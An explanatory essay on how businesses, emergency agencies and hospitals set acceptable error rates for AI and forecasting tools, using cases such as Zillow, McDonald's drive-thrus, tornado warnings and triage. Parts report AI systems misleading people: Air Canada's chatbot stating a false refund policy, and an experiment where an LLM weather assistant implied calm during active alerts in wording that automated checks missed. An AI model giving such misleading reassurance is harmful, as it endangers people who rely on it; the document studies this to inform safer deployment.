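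A refused suggestion may still be a good one. In Kahn (2021), *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, the airline's director of flight operations gives the example of a route that heads for a dangerous storm because the program predicts the storm will be gone before the aircraft arrives. The prediction may be right, but the dispatcher can choose another route to be safe. Dispatchers also turn down efficient routes that they expect the FAA to reject. The acceptance share therefore measures how often a suggestion was good enough for a cautious expert to act on, not how often suggestions were accurate.

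The harm from a poor suggestion depends on what is wrong with it. If the dispatcher rejects it, the airline loses a little of the dispatcher's time. If the dispatcher accepts a route that turns out to be slow, the airline loses some minutes and fuel. The AI routes in the trial saved an average of 5.3 minutes per flight, so if a bad route loses about as much as a good one saves, the airline gains overall as long as more than half of the accepted routes are good. The total saving is also modest. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) puts it at roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, while the airline burned about 750 million a year before the pandemic.

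A route into a storm is a more serious error, and the airline relies on the dispatcher, the pilots and air traffic control to catch it. Refusing a good route loses only a few minutes, so the dispatcher should need little reason to refuse a route. The airline told Skift (2021) that Flyways "isn't mission-critical", because dispatchers can do their job without it. That is a large part of why the airline can accept a program whose advice dispatchers often decline.

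### Drive-through orders

McDonald's began testing voice ordering at ten Chicago drive-throughs in 2021 and later worked with IBM on the technology. It ended the trial in 2024, even though drive-through errors seem easy to tolerate. A misheard order wastes a burger or a drink, the customer usually notices, and an employee can fix it in a minute or two.

In 2022, analysts at the investment bank BTIG put the accuracy of McDonald's AI drive-thru ordering system at 24 Illinois restaurants in the low 80% range. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before using the system more widely, Restaurant Dive reported. Customers posted videos of the system misunderstanding them, and ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* reported scores of complaints. McDonald's then told its franchisees that it would switch the system off in more than 100 restaurants by 26 July 2024.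 In the message, which Restaurant Business obtained and reported in *McDonald's is ending its drive-thru AI test*, the company said it wanted to explore voice ordering more broadly and didn't blame accuracy.

Even so, at these accuracy rates, errors that each cost little could make the system too expensive. The restaurant wants to free an employee from taking orders. If one order in five or six is wrong, somebody has to keep listening, and the restaurant is paying for both the system and the employee.

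McDonald's now expects its new system, Archy, to free at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant. Suppose an hour is worth $18, the restaurant takes 5,000 drive-through orders a week, and replacing a wrong meal costs $5. The $900 labour saving covers 180 wrong meals, or 3.6% of orders. If the crew catch 80% of the mistakes before the car leaves, the system can get up to 18% of orders wrong and still pay for itself. If they catch only half, the limit is 7.2%. Time spent on corrections and customers who don't come back would lower both limits, though an employee taking the orders would also make some mistakes.

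*McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Archy is about 90% accurate. If that means one order in ten is wrong, Archy would make money in the first of these invented restaurants and lose money in the second. Its accuracy is also below the 95% that McDonald's reportedly wanted in 2022, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. McDonald's still plans to start the US rollout in 2027, according to *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026).

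The wider system around Archy also checks bags before they leave the window, and 10,000 restaurants already use scales to help with this. A scale can detect a missing box of fries, but it can only compare the bag's weight with the order on file. If Archy records the wrong burger and the kitchen makes it, the weight will match, and the customer or the crew still has to catch the error.

Checkers & Rally's also uses voice AI, which takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the number that need help from the crew has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Fewer handoffs make the system cheaper to run, but whether they also mean fewer wrong meals depends on whether the AI still hands orders to the crew when it should.

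Some mistakes harm a business by more than the price of a meal. Taco Bell reconsidered its own voice ordering after a man ordered 18,000 cups of water, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*. An employee could cancel that order in seconds, but canceling it would not undo the publicity.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and later applied for a partial refund. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

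In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for giving a customer inaccurate information. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The loss was tiny for an airline, but the tribunal did not accept the error because a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and it found that Air Canada had not done so.

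Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. In effect, it was relying on customers to catch the chatbot's errors. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A customer in Moffatt's position would also be poorly placed to catch such a mistake, since it came to light only when the airline refused the refund, after the money was spent.

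Air Canada could have paid the fare difference when Moffatt first complained, which would have saved it C$161.14 in interest and fees and months of correspondence. The ruling makes the company pay for its chatbot's mistakes but doesn't limit how often the chatbot may be wrong, so a company willing to pay can keep its chatbot. The bill could still grow quickly, because a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. A thousand customers with Moffatt's loss would be owed about C$650,000.

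### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, lost far more through errors that all went the same way. Its Zillow Offers business used algorithms to help price the houses it bought from their owners to resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow Group then reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for.

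An average error of that size doesn't have to be ruinous. Suppose a company buys 9,680 houses and misjudges each by $30,000, with equal chances of being too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total error will usually be less than $6 million in either direction. If every estimate is $30,000 too high, the company loses about $290 million. A test that scored the algorithm on the average size of its errors would give both cases the same score.

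Zillow had reason to expect the second pattern. Its houses were all exposed to the same housing market, so a wrong price forecast would affect thousands of purchases at once. Sellers can also refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, so even a buyer whose offers are right on average ends up with too many of the houses it overvalued. And a seller who is paid too much has no reason to complain, unlike a drive-through customer who gets the wrong meal.

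The errors also took time to show. Zillow was buying about three houses for every one it sold, so it had completed many purchases before resale prices could reveal a problem. When it announced the write-down, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it still expected to buy in the fourth quarter.

Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive said that house prices were far harder to forecast than expected and that expanding would bring "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility". Zillow Group reported that the Homes segment lost $881 million before tax over the year. By February 2022 the company had sold, or agreed to sell, more than 85% of the remaining houses (The Real Deal, 2022). It lost about $25,000 before interest on each house it sold, less than it had feared.

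### Recoverable and unrecoverable losses

Zillow survived because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of that third quarter. The same losses would have bankrupted a company with a tenth as much, so whether a business can recover depends partly on its reserves. Whether a customer can recover depends on getting a refund, as Moffatt eventually did, and on whether money can repair the harm.

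At a drive-through, the same kind of mishearing can cause a recoverable or an unrecoverable loss. The restaurant can replace a burger if the system misses "no pickles", but a customer may be in hospital before anyone notices that it missed "no peanuts". Suppose a chain takes 1.1 million voice orders a month, one order in 1,000 mentions an allergy, and the system gets 10% of those wrong. If the crew catch half of the errors, 660 wrong meals a year reach customers with allergies. If one in 1,000 of those meals causes a severe reaction, the chain can expect about two severe reactions every three years.

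Having an employee handle every order that mentions an allergy would be much cheaper for the chain than making the whole system more accurate. It would add about 13,000 orders a year to the crew's work, or 0.1% of the total, and would not change the error rate for pickles. This only works if the system recognises when a customer mentions an allergy, so the chain needs a strict requirement for that task.

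As in business, some errors in an emergency plan are tolerable and others aren't. A county that sends 50 too many sandwiches to a shelter loses a little money, which it can tolerate about as easily as a restaurant can. It can't accept the same error rate in its list of residents who need oxygen.

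## How do emergency managers decide what is accurate enough?

In a quiet month, a county can check its list of residents who need oxygen by phoning everyone on it. When the river is rising, staff may only have time to send the list to the drivers. The same mistakes do more harm then because fewer people get a chance to correct them.

Suppose an AI system drafts a standing plan, and the county's review catches 60% of the dangerous errors. An exercise then catches half of what remains, and a state reviewer catches 30% of the rest. About 14% of the errors survive (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7). During a flood, one tired official might read an AI-generated evacuation plan once and catch 40% of its dangerous errors, so 60% survive. If the county tolerates the same number of surviving errors in both plans, the system can make about four times as many dangerous errors in the standing plan. This estimate assumes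 that later checks catch what earlier ones missed, but an omission that escapes one reviewer may well escape the next.

Some errors in a standing plan are unacceptable even though there is time to review it. If a county updates its plan every four years, an error that reviewers miss may affect several emergencies. An evacuation order applies to a single emergency, but officials can't fully undo it. If they cancel it an hour later, patients may already have left a hospital and cars may have filled the road that fire engines need.

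### A pilot, three exercises and a survey of products

FEMA chose slow planning work for its trial of generative AI. Its *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes a tool that helps communities draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how they will reduce damage from future disasters, for example by raising houses or enlarging drains. Local governments need an approved plan to qualify for some FEMA grants. Two of the grant programmes allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023.

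FEMA picked communities in its Regions II and VI because they varied and were at different stages of planning. The communities use the tool with public FEMA documents and existing mitigation plans, and add local information about population and environment. Staff take online training in how the tool works, how to write instructions for it, and what its limits are. FEMA also promises regular audits, data checks and human review of the output.

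These steps suit a document that several people will read before anyone acts on it. But FEMA gives no accuracy figure that the tool must meet and reports no results, so the pilot doesn't yet show how many errors the tool makes or how many the reviewers catch. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, drew on the pilot for its January 2025 guide to using generative AI, which offers lessons on running such projects but no evidence that the plans are accurate. Even when planners have plenty of time, a wrong flood depth in a mitigation plan could leave a town with drains that are too small for decades.

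*Emergency Operations Center of the Future Technology Exercises* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, asked emergency managers what they wanted from new technology. The laboratory held the exercises that spring in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle, and firefighters, police, hospital staff and utility staff also took part. The Nashua exercise concentrated on AI, the Boulder exercise on sharing information, and the Seattle exercise on getting organisations to work together. All three dealt with mitigation because it gets less attention than response and the organisers thought technology could help most there.

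Small groups first listed what a successful tool must do, such as speed up decisions during an incident, and what it must avoid, such as inaccuracy and mental overload. The groups then chose cards describing what a technology could do, what it would look like and how people would control it, and explained each choice. Finally, they imagined a fully working version and discussed how it might cause harm or be misused. The exercises produced 13 technology profiles, including one for generating alerts in real time and one for an AI agent that informs the public.

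The participants tested no working version of these 13 ideas, so the exercises produced no error rates. The criteria are still informative because they expose a trade-off. A manager who wants both faster decisions and no inaccuracy will have to give up some of one to get the other, and the groups did not specify how much. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study that draws on workshops with American emergency managers, found that most were cautious and held that AI must supplement human judgement when lives are at stake. That principle leaves the decision to a person but does not set an acceptable error rate for the AI's advice.

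A county that wants to buy such a tool has many to choose from. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, searched the market and found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies. About 53% of the products support response, the phase with the least time for checking, while 36% support recovery and 12% support preparedness.

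Jensen and colleagues didn't test or rank the products, and they relied almost entirely on public information. They say research on whether large language models can effectively support emergency management tasks still needs funding. Companies rarely provide verifiable assurance about how they govern their AI, and more than 40% of the products are general tools not designed specifically for emergencies. They propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on *Consumer Reports*, to evaluate products for buyers. Until one exists, each county has to run its own tests or rely on the seller's claims.

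Most of the products also stop working when the internet connection fails, as it often does in a disaster. A program that gives correct routes 99% of the time but is offline for a fifth of the emergency supplies a correct route only about 79% of the time. A useful requirement would therefore cover both accuracy and availability. FEMA's pilot, the exercises and the survey don't give a county a number for either one.

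### Tornado warnings

US tornado warnings have numerical goals that explicitly allow many false alarms. The National Weather Service issues two main kinds of alert. A watch means that conditions favour tornadoes and typically lasts six to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). A local office issues a warning when somebody has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. People can respond to a watch by charging their phones and staying near shelter, but a warning may give them only minutes.

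*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the US Commerce Department's inspector general, examined tornado warnings. Its false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, or 100% minus the positive predictive value. Detection is the share of a tornado's time on the ground that a warning covers, averaged over all tornadoes. Some recent detection results come from *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dataset last updated in March 2024.

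| Measure | Goal | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At least 72% | Below the goal since fiscal year 2011; 57%, 58% and 61% in three years of NOAA data |
| False-alarm ratio | At most 71% | Goal met in 9 of 12 years |
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Below the goal since fiscal year 2011; roughly 8 minutes since 2017 |

The lead time of 8 minutes comes from Bewley and colleagues' comparison of two ways to calculate it. The official method gives a lead time 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer than the older method does, so the older figure is about 7 minutes and the official one about 8.

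A false-alarm ratio of 71% is compatible with a sensible decision threshold, even though it sounds poor. If 29% of warnings come true on average, and forecasters warn whenever the probability passes some threshold, that threshold must be 29% or lower. By the formula for the decision threshold, the forecasters are treating a missed tornado as at least 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If their threshold is 10%, they are treating it as nine times as bad. The threshold can't be worked out from the goal alone, because the goal is an average over all warnings and the threshold is the lowest probability at which forecasters warn.

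Meeting both goals requires better forecasts, because it is hard to do by changing the threshold alone. The Weather Service reported about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, and NOAA puts the number of warnings at about 2,900 a year. Raising detection from 58% to 72% would mean detecting about 200 more tornadoes a year. If the extra warnings cover the doubtful storms and only one in ten comes true, forecasters would have to issue 2,000 more warnings. Of these, 1,800 would be false alarms, raising the false-alarm ratio from 71% to about 79%.

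The National Weather Service has changed the balance between missed tornadoes and false alarms over time. *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* lists a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 77% for 2005, with goals of 76% and 74% for 2008 to 2011. The current goals of 72% and 71% allow more misses in return for fewer false alarms. Part of the difference may come from how warnings are scored. In October 2007 the Weather Service switched from warning whole counties to outlining each storm's likely path, and a tornado can more easily fall outside a smaller area.

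After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri, forecasters seem to have accepted more missed tornadoes in order to reduce false alarms. Detection and lead time got worse, while the false-alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish why, but they cite a paper with a possible explanation. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) offers the explanation that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings to avoid false alarms, so they issued fewer warnings and missed more tornadoes. Better forecasting would normally improve both detection and the false-alarm ratio, so there is reason to suspect a change of threshold when one improves and the other gets worse.

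Environment Canada, the country's weather service, can also mention a possible tornado by adding a sentence to a severe thunderstorm warning. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* reports that 1,660 thunderstorm warnings, 43% of the total, included such a sentence in 2022, far more than the number of tornadoes. The sentence protects the agency from the charge that it never mentioned a tornado, but it appears in so many warnings that people learn little from it about which storms are likely to produce one.

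### What the averages leave out

The official averages mostly reflect weak tornadoes because those are the most common. On average, 44 tornadoes a year reach EF3 or above on the six-level Enhanced Fujita scale, which estimates wind speed from damage. Bewley and colleagues found that warnings for these stronger tornadoes had met the lead-time goal since 2008, although the average for all tornadoes had fallen short since 2011. For a manager deciding whether to rely on warnings, the result for strong tornadoes is more reassuring than the overall average. But it is little help in planning for people in mobile homes, because weaker tornadoes can kill them too.

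Lead time also depends on how it is measured. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. The older measure uses the start of the path, where people had no warning, so it gives a lead time of zero. The official measure averages over each minute of the tornado's path and gives 2.65 minutes. When a warning is in place before a tornado forms, each extra minute on the ground adds about 30 seconds to the official lead time, even if the forecaster did nothing differently. A county that writes a lead-time requirement for an AI warning system would need to specify which measure it uses.

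Results also vary widely between local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes, and Bewley and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. A national average can therefore mislead a county manager about the warnings the county receives.

The most important gap is that the Weather Service has no official measure of deaths and losses. It can therefore show whether it met the 71% goal but has little evidence that 71% is the right goal. In its reply to the evaluation, the Weather Service's parent agency explained that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and half of those kill one person. The number of deaths in a year depends heavily on whether a strong tornado hits a town. The agency still agreed to test a measure based on deaths for internal use.

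### Do false alarms cost lives?

Roulston and Smith had to assume how strongly false alarms discourage people from responding. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in US tornado records from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios, controlling for tornado strength and other factors. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

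The effect was about as large as the benefit of longer lead times. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. Their result therefore supports neither the higher threshold that forecasters seem to have adopted after 2011 nor a lower one.

Later surveys have produced conflicting results on how people respond to false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although the residents' own estimates of the ratio didn't match the real one. In a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's real ratio and protective action. People who believed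 false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

Researchers can ask about behaviour directly in surveys, but people don't always do what they say they would. Casualty records avoid that problem but don't show why people died. For example, an area with poor radar coverage might have both more false alarms and less useful warnings, which could explain some of the pattern Simmons and Sutter found. It is also unclear how the local false-alarm ratio would change residents' behaviour if they don't know it, unless it affects them through the local officials and broadcasters who pass warnings on.

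The evidence is strong enough that managers shouldn't treat false alarms as harmless, but it is too inconsistent to give the exact number of extra deaths per false alarm, which managers would need to set a precise threshold.

### The Los Angeles County alert of January 2025

On 9 January 2025, with several fires burning around Los Angeles, county officials tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth fire, on the county's western side. The warning instead reached phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million residents. The county sent a correction within about half an hour, but more mistaken alerts reached phones that night and the next day. If each resident lost only five minutes to the first alert, the total would be more than 800,000 hours.

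An investigation that Congressman Robert Garcia published in May 2025 found that the county had outlined the right area, but that the outline probably failed to upload to the federal alerting system. The software showed the official no warning that the outline was missing. The message also didn't include the name of the fire or the places at risk, so people far away couldn't easily tell that it wasn't meant for them.

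A day and a half earlier, the county had made the opposite error. The Los Angeles Times reported that residents of west Altadena received evacuation orders for the Eaton fire at about 3:30 a.m., hours after the fire had reached their area. Nearly everyone killed by the fire died in west Altadena.

Officials were right to warn the people near the Kenneth fire, so the false alarm had nothing to do with the threshold for sending an alert. Demanding more certainty before every alert would make late orders more likely. Software that blocks any alert without a target area would have stopped the false alarm and delayed other warnings by no more than a moment. Genasys, the company that makes the alert software, has since added safeguards. Before a county accepts a false-alarm rate as necessary for catching more real emergencies, it should find out how many of its false alarms come from faults it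 can fix.

### Alerts written by AI

A language model with the right information could do well at naming the fire and the streets at risk. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes why some people in the field want to try. Emergency managers tend to write alerts in jargon and leave out information, and companies want to sell them help with public communication. Most agencies don't permit employees to use generative AI, but Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, and most other experts think many employees probably use it anyway.

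Myers told Bittle about a case from October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias threatened the Gulf Coast. A county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic to focus residents on the local danger. The manager published the result, which showed where a "sting jet" of strong winds might hit the coast. A meteorologist told Myers that the graphic was inaccurate. A clear graphic of the wrong danger can do more harm than a confusing paragraph, because more people will act on it.

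A ban doesn't solve this if employees ignore it. It may even make errors less likely to be caught, since someone who isn't supposed to be using a chatbot has a reason not to ask a colleague to check the result. An agency that permits AI drafts can at least require a meteorologist to approve anything about the weather.

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured how a preparedness assistant built on Anthropic's Claude handles real severe-weather alerts. The experiment replayed 117 cases, of which 69 had an active US alert, 32 had none, and 16 were outside the United States. The main error of interest was false reassurance, where the assistant implied that conditions were calm while a warning was active.

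| Version of the assistant | False reassurance during an active alert |
|---|---|
| Sees official alerts, full instructions | 0 of 66 |
| Sees official alerts, neutral instructions | 0 of 69 |
| Doesn't see alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| Doesn't see alerts, with an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (45%) |

There was no sign that telling the assistant to admit that it couldn't see alerts helped, and the difference between 38% and 45% could easily be chance. The responses misled by implication, and none denied that an alert existed. Implication is harder than denial for a reader or a simple program to spot. An automated check that searched for certain wording missed 53 of the 57 cases.

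With access to alerts, the assistant avoided false reassurance under both the neutral and the full instructions, so a county that tested only for misses would rate the two versions equally. But when there was no alert, the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5% of cases with the neutral instructions and in none with the full instructions. Fadurudeen traced part of this difference to a single sentence in the instructions, so a small edit to a working system could bring back some of the false alarms.

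The results are limited because one person labelled the responses, and zero failures in 66 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5%. Fadurudeen also describes two faults that are common in similar systems. They treat the Weather Service's test messages as real alerts, and a limit on the length of the model's processing causes failures in complex cases, which could well include the worst storms. Even so, the experiment suggests that a county should start by connecting the assistant to official alerts, which removed far more misses than any change in wording, and by testing it on quiet days as well as stormy ones.

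### Federal rules on "high-impact" AI

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats an AI system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services.

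Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect expected real use and assess its likely effects in writing. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Under the memo, agencies had a year to adopt these practices and had to stop using high-impact systems that didn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and small, time-limited pilots can be exempt.

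The memo sets no accuracy figure, so each agency decides what result is good enough for its purpose. That makes sense for rules that cover both benefit claims and dam controls, but two agencies could test the same evacuation tool and accept very different error rates. The memo also doesn't bind the counties and cities that run most emergency operations centres. Its safeguards depend on whether AI output is a principal basis for a decision, so an agency could describe a system as a drafting aid and apply fewer of them, even if officials approve nearly every draft unchanged.

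### Dispatch and triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists some emergency systems as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, or set priorities for dispatch, as well as triage systems that sort emergency patients by how urgently they need care. A program that drafts a county's flood plan isn't obviously on the list, but one that decides which trapped residents ambulances should reach first probably is. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

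Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The 2024 Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus, an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for this category to 2 December 2027.

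The Act doesn't set a number either, but it lets the developer choose first, whereas the American memo leaves the choice to the agency. A published accuracy level would help an ambulance service compare products if it reported the errors that matter separately. If 5% of emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, a system that misses 60% of them can still classify 97% of all calls correctly. The ambulance service would need the developer to state the miss rate for cardiac arrests, and would still have to decide how many misses it could accept.

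## How do hospitals decide what is accurate enough?

Hospital staff use forecasts, schedules, priority lists and alarms, and they can reasonably accept far more errors from some of these than from others. The table compares four common tasks by the consequences of an error and who could correct it.

| Task | What an error does | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting beds and staff | Patients wait for a bed, or staffed beds stay empty | Bed planners, over hours or days |
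| Scheduling operating theatres | Later operations start late, or a theatre stands idle | Theatre managers, during the day |
| Ordering patients by urgency | A very ill patient waits, or a less ill one takes up scarce staff | Staff who look at waiting patients again |
| Warning that a patient is deteriorating | Treatment starts late, or staff check a patient needlessly | Nurses and doctors who notice the illness themselves, sometimes within minutes |

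### Beds and staff

Bed planners at a London teaching hospital get an email at 06:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 22:00 with a forecast of total emergency admissions over the next four and eight hours. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. For each adult in the emergency department, a model estimates the probability of admission from details such as age, test results and location in the department. The system uses 12 models for different stages of a visit, because staff know much less about a patient after 15 minutes than after four hours. It then combines the probabilities into the forecast, allowing for the time admission takes and for patients who haven't arrived yet.

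Over 97 days ending in March 2020, the 16:00 forecast of admissions by midnight was wrong by an average of 4.0 patients, or 17%. The conventional method, a six-week average, was wrong by 6.5 patients, or 32%. Errors about individual patients matter little here, because a patient who unexpectedly goes home frees a bed for one who unexpectedly stays.

The planners still have to decide how many beds to prepare. Suppose the forecast is 24 admissions, its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a patient without a bed is four times as bad as a staffed bed that stays empty. The hospital should then keep adding beds as long as the chance of needing the next one is above the decision threshold of 20%. It should prepare about 28 beds if the forecast's average error is 4.0 patients and about 31 if it is 6.5, so the more accurate forecast lets it staff three fewer beds at the same risk of running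 short.

The London forecasts for the eight-hour period tended to be too low, so planners who relied on them would need a larger margin than if the errors were centred on zero. The forecasts' advantage over the conventional method also shrank in data from the pandemic, when the average error was 4.2 patients for the forecasts and 4.9 for the conventional method. In December 2020 the hospital introduced same-day emergency care to avoid unnecessary admissions, which changed how the department worked. King and colleagues retrained the models on newer data, and every night the system now updates its estimates of how long admission takes. A hospital that tested such a forecast only once could be relying on an outdated error rate.

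England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a tool that forecasts daily emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead, by age group, so that local managers can plan shifts and beds. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes it as about twice as accurate as a baseline model. Managers can't work out how many spare beds to keep from that figure, because it doesn't give the error in patients. But users can compare the tool's recent forecasts with actual admissions, according to NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025). A manager can use those results to work out the local error and revise a plan as the date approaches. In December 2025, 50 NHS organisations were using the tool, with 170 active users a month, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*.

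An error of four beds would matter much more in intensive care, where a hospital has far fewer beds. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (2026) describes a model that forecasts how many intensive care beds patients will need after planned surgery. At two major NHS hospital sites, the model did at least as well as the existing booking systems in the three days before surgery, when a hospital still has time to review a doubtful case or move an operation.

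### Operating theatres

If an operation runs over, the next patient waits and staff may have to stay late. If it finishes early, the operating theatre may sit empty. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated cost of $36 to $37 per minute of theatre time, or about $2,200 an hour.

Researchers built a model to predict how long each operation at a Philadelphia hospital will take. They trained it on 46,767 operations and tested it on 8,728 later ones, without using it for scheduling. Its average error was 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 minutes for the estimates built into the hospital's record system. It underestimated 9.7% of operations by more than an hour, compared with 13.8% for the existing system.

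Rosenthal and colleagues chose the version of their model with the smallest squared error, partly to avoid large errors. In this measure, one 60-minute error counts as much as four 30-minute errors. This suits a theatre schedule, because short gaps between operations can absorb several small delays but not a long one. But the measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so a hospital that considers overruns worse would still need to add time to the predictions.

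The average also hides a group of difficult cases. About 22% of the operations had no suitable history of similar cases, and the model underestimated the length of 23% of these by more than an hour. The hospital could schedule such operations last in the day, when an overrun delays no other patient, instead of waiting for a model that predicts them well.

Some evidence suggests that better predictions help patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* summarises a randomised trial with 683 patients in which a prediction model improved accuracy and shortened patients' waits, but made no difference to the time between operations.

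### Urgency in the emergency department

Nurses triage patients as they arrive in an emergency department. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (most urgent) to level V. Under-triage (a miss) means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage (a false alarm) means rating them as more urgent.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020. Nurses rated 28.9% of patients as more urgent than they were (over-triage) and 3.3% as less urgent (under-triage), a ratio of nearly nine to one. One would expect that balance from staff who think under-triage is much worse.

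The 3.3% is a share of all patients, most of whom weren't critically ill. Among those who were, the nurses recognised only 66%.

Sax and colleagues judged each decision by the care the patient later received, which the nurse couldn't know, so some of the over-triage was reasonable caution. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) points out that over-triage still harms other patients by worsening crowding. A department that rated everyone as urgent would have no under-triage, but it would have no way to choose whom to treat first.

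Hospitals might be able to avoid some under-triage without increasing over-triage. Among under-triaged level III patients who later received an urgent drug, about half received concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who needed dextrose were taking insulin or another diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar too far. A department could check the blood sugar of patients who take these drugs when they arrive, which would require far fewer resources than raising everyone's priority.

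### Trauma triage as an unequal error budget

Paramedics also have to decide whether to take an injured patient to the nearest hospital or to a trauma centre, which specialises in severe injuries. A mistake here is harder to correct than a wrong place in the waiting room, because moving the patient later takes another journey. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that severely injured patients taken directly to a trauma centre are 30% less likely to die within 48 hours than those taken elsewhere. Taking a patient with a minor injury to a trauma centre uses staff and beds that someone else may need, but the patient seldom dies as a result.

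The American College of Surgeons therefore sets unequal limits. It recommends at most 5% under-triage and accepts up to 35% over-triage, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives the over-triage limit as 50%. Allowing more over-triage than under-triage lets a trauma system reduce under-triage by sending more doubtful cases to trauma centres.

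Trauma systems often exceed the first limit by a wide margin. Tillmann and colleagues studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario between 2009 and 2020. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre. Ontario's many misses and few false alarms were almost the reverse of what the College's limits allow. Distance may explain part of this, because the rules let ambulances bypass a local hospital only if a trauma centre was usually within 30 minutes by road.

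The comparison with the College's limits depends on which group of patients is used to calculate the rates. Ontario's 12.3% over-triage rate is a share of patients with minor injuries. As a share of patients who arrived directly at trauma centres, over-triage was 52.9%, which exceeds either version of the limit.

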